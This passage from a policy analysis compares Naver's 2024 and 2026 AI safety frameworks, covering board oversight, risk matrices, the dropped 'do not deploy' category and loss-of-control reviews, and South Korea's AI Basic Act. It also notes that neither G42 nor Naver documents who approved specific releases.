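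The board of directors, with its risk management committee, is the third layer. Naver calls it the "final decision-making body" on AI safety matters within the framework's scope. Read literally, this could cover every AI service the company has, and the directors can't vote on each update. Some matters must be selected for the board, but ASF 2.0 has no rule for choosing them. The working group remains in the second layer, next to the CRO, and may still choose which issues to raise, though Naver no longer describes that as the group's job.

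Most of the daily work goes through CHEC 2.0 (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethics and Safety Considerations), which covers a service from planning to evaluation after launch. Naver describes it as guidance for service teams and collaboration with the AI Safety Center, and a consultation doesn't normally require the consent of whoever is consulted. ASF 2.0 has no stated procedure for taking a dispute to the directors if a service team rejects the center's advice. Naver also seeks advice from independent outside experts on "key decision-making processes", but they have no stated power to block anything.

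### From "do not deploy" to safeguards

Naver's 2024 and 2026 frameworks each include a matrix that sorts AI systems or services by risk. The 2024 matrix sorts systems by their purpose and how much they need safety guardrails. The 2026 matrix sorts services by domain, how widely people will use them and their likely impact.

| Framework | Category | What Naver should do |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | General purpose, low need for guardrails | Deploy and monitor |
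| 2024 | Special purpose, low need for guardrails | Open only to authorized users |
| 2024 | General purpose, high need for guardrails | Withhold deployment until it takes additional safety measures |
| 2024 | Special purpose, high need for guardrails | Do not deploy |
| 2026 | General domain, narrow use, low impact | Set safeguards, then respond to problems after launch |
| 2026 | General domain, high expected impact | Set safeguards in advance |
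| 2026 | Special domain, low impact | Set safeguards in advance |
| 2026 | Special domain, high impact | Assess impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards |

Two of the four categories in the 2024 framework required Naver to hold a system back, but none of the categories in the 2026 version, ASF 2.0, does. Even for the riskiest services, ASF 2.0 calls for an assessment and further evaluation but doesn't specify what should happen if the assessment goes badly. Elsewhere Naver writes that it uses safety evaluations to "determine whether the service meets our safety standards", which implies that a service could fail. But it doesn't publish the standards or state that failure blocks a launch.

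Naver described the older matrix's "do not deploy" category as something that might arise "in theory", so the matrix was less strict than it looks, though staff could at least cite it. In December 2025, METR counted Naver among nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, citing this part of the 2024 framework, which has no equivalent in ASF 2.0.

Naver has also changed what "special" means. In 2024, its example of a special use was making biochemical weapons. In 2026, the special domain consists of areas where a South Korean law treats AI as high-impact. Suppose Naver wanted to put a new model that could give real help with a biological weapon into a general search service. Under the 2024 framework, the team would have to block that ability and withhold the system until the safeguards worked. Under the 2026 matrix, the service would most likely belong to the general domain, where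 the strictest instruction is to set suitable safeguards in advance. A sensible team would block the ability under either framework, but only the 2024 framework clearly requires a delay if the block doesn't work.

ASF 2.0 also omits loss of control, which Naver defined in 2024 as AI systems causing the "severe disempowerment of the human species". Naver had aimed to evaluate its frontier systems for this risk every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold, and suggested estimating performance from the amount of computing used in training. ASF 2.0 leaves out these reviews too. It instead combines three groups to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") with three values (physical safety, economic value and freedom from unjust discrimination).

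Naver may still conduct the quarterly reviews. It reissued the 2024 framework under the AI Safety Center's name, which might mean that it considers both documents in force, or only that it was organizing its archive. The reviews were never closely tied to releases, because the 2024 framework didn't assign them to anyone or set a result that would stop a launch.

### What South Korea's AI Basic Act changes

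Naver's ASF 2.0 bases its special domain on the definition of high-impact AI in the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Naver therefore can't simply decide for itself that a sensitive service is ordinary. If lawmakers widened the definition, more services would fall into the special domain without any change to Naver's framework.

Naver itself rates the service's impact as high or low, and does the impact assessment before launch only if the rating is high. ASF 2.0 doesn't cite any part of the Act that names an approver or requires a vote by the directors.

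Korean company law may matter more for Naver's directors. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists directors' general oversight duties, the AI Basic Act and privacy rules among the ways South Korea addresses the risks of using AI. Naver's directors could therefore have some responsibility for AI risks even if nobody brings them a particular release, though a general duty to oversee does not amount to a duty to approve releases.

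ASF 2.0 doesn't name the current CRO, the head of the AI Safety Center or the members of the risk management committee, and it mentions neither Ha nor the Future AI Center.

### Has either company documented an approval?

Neither G42's transparency report nor Naver's two frameworks document who approved any named release.

G42 probably has the records, because it keeps a repository that tracks every model it develops from the design phase onwards, including updates, tests, risk assessments and uses. It files sensitive uses separately, and in October 2025 it was also adding RAI information to its model cards. The report mentions Jais only to describe a training program whose participants added 14 billion tokens (pieces of text) and two Gulf dialects to the model. It doesn't record which committee reviewed Jais or whether the RAI Team signed off on it.

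Naver names AI Briefing, AI Shopping Agent and AI Tab as products it launched before ASF 2.0. The shopping agent would be a useful test of the new system, because Naver expects agents to reason and act on their own within limits that users set, and a mistake could cost people money. If the agent isn't high-impact AI under the Act, it belongs to the general domain. Its service team would then need to set safeguards in advance with the AI Safety Center's guidance, but ASF 2.0 wouldn't require the team to take it to the directors. The framework doesn't give the agent's risk category, but Naver promises regular publications on its safety work, including an AI Safety Progress Report, where it could disclose the category and who approved the product.
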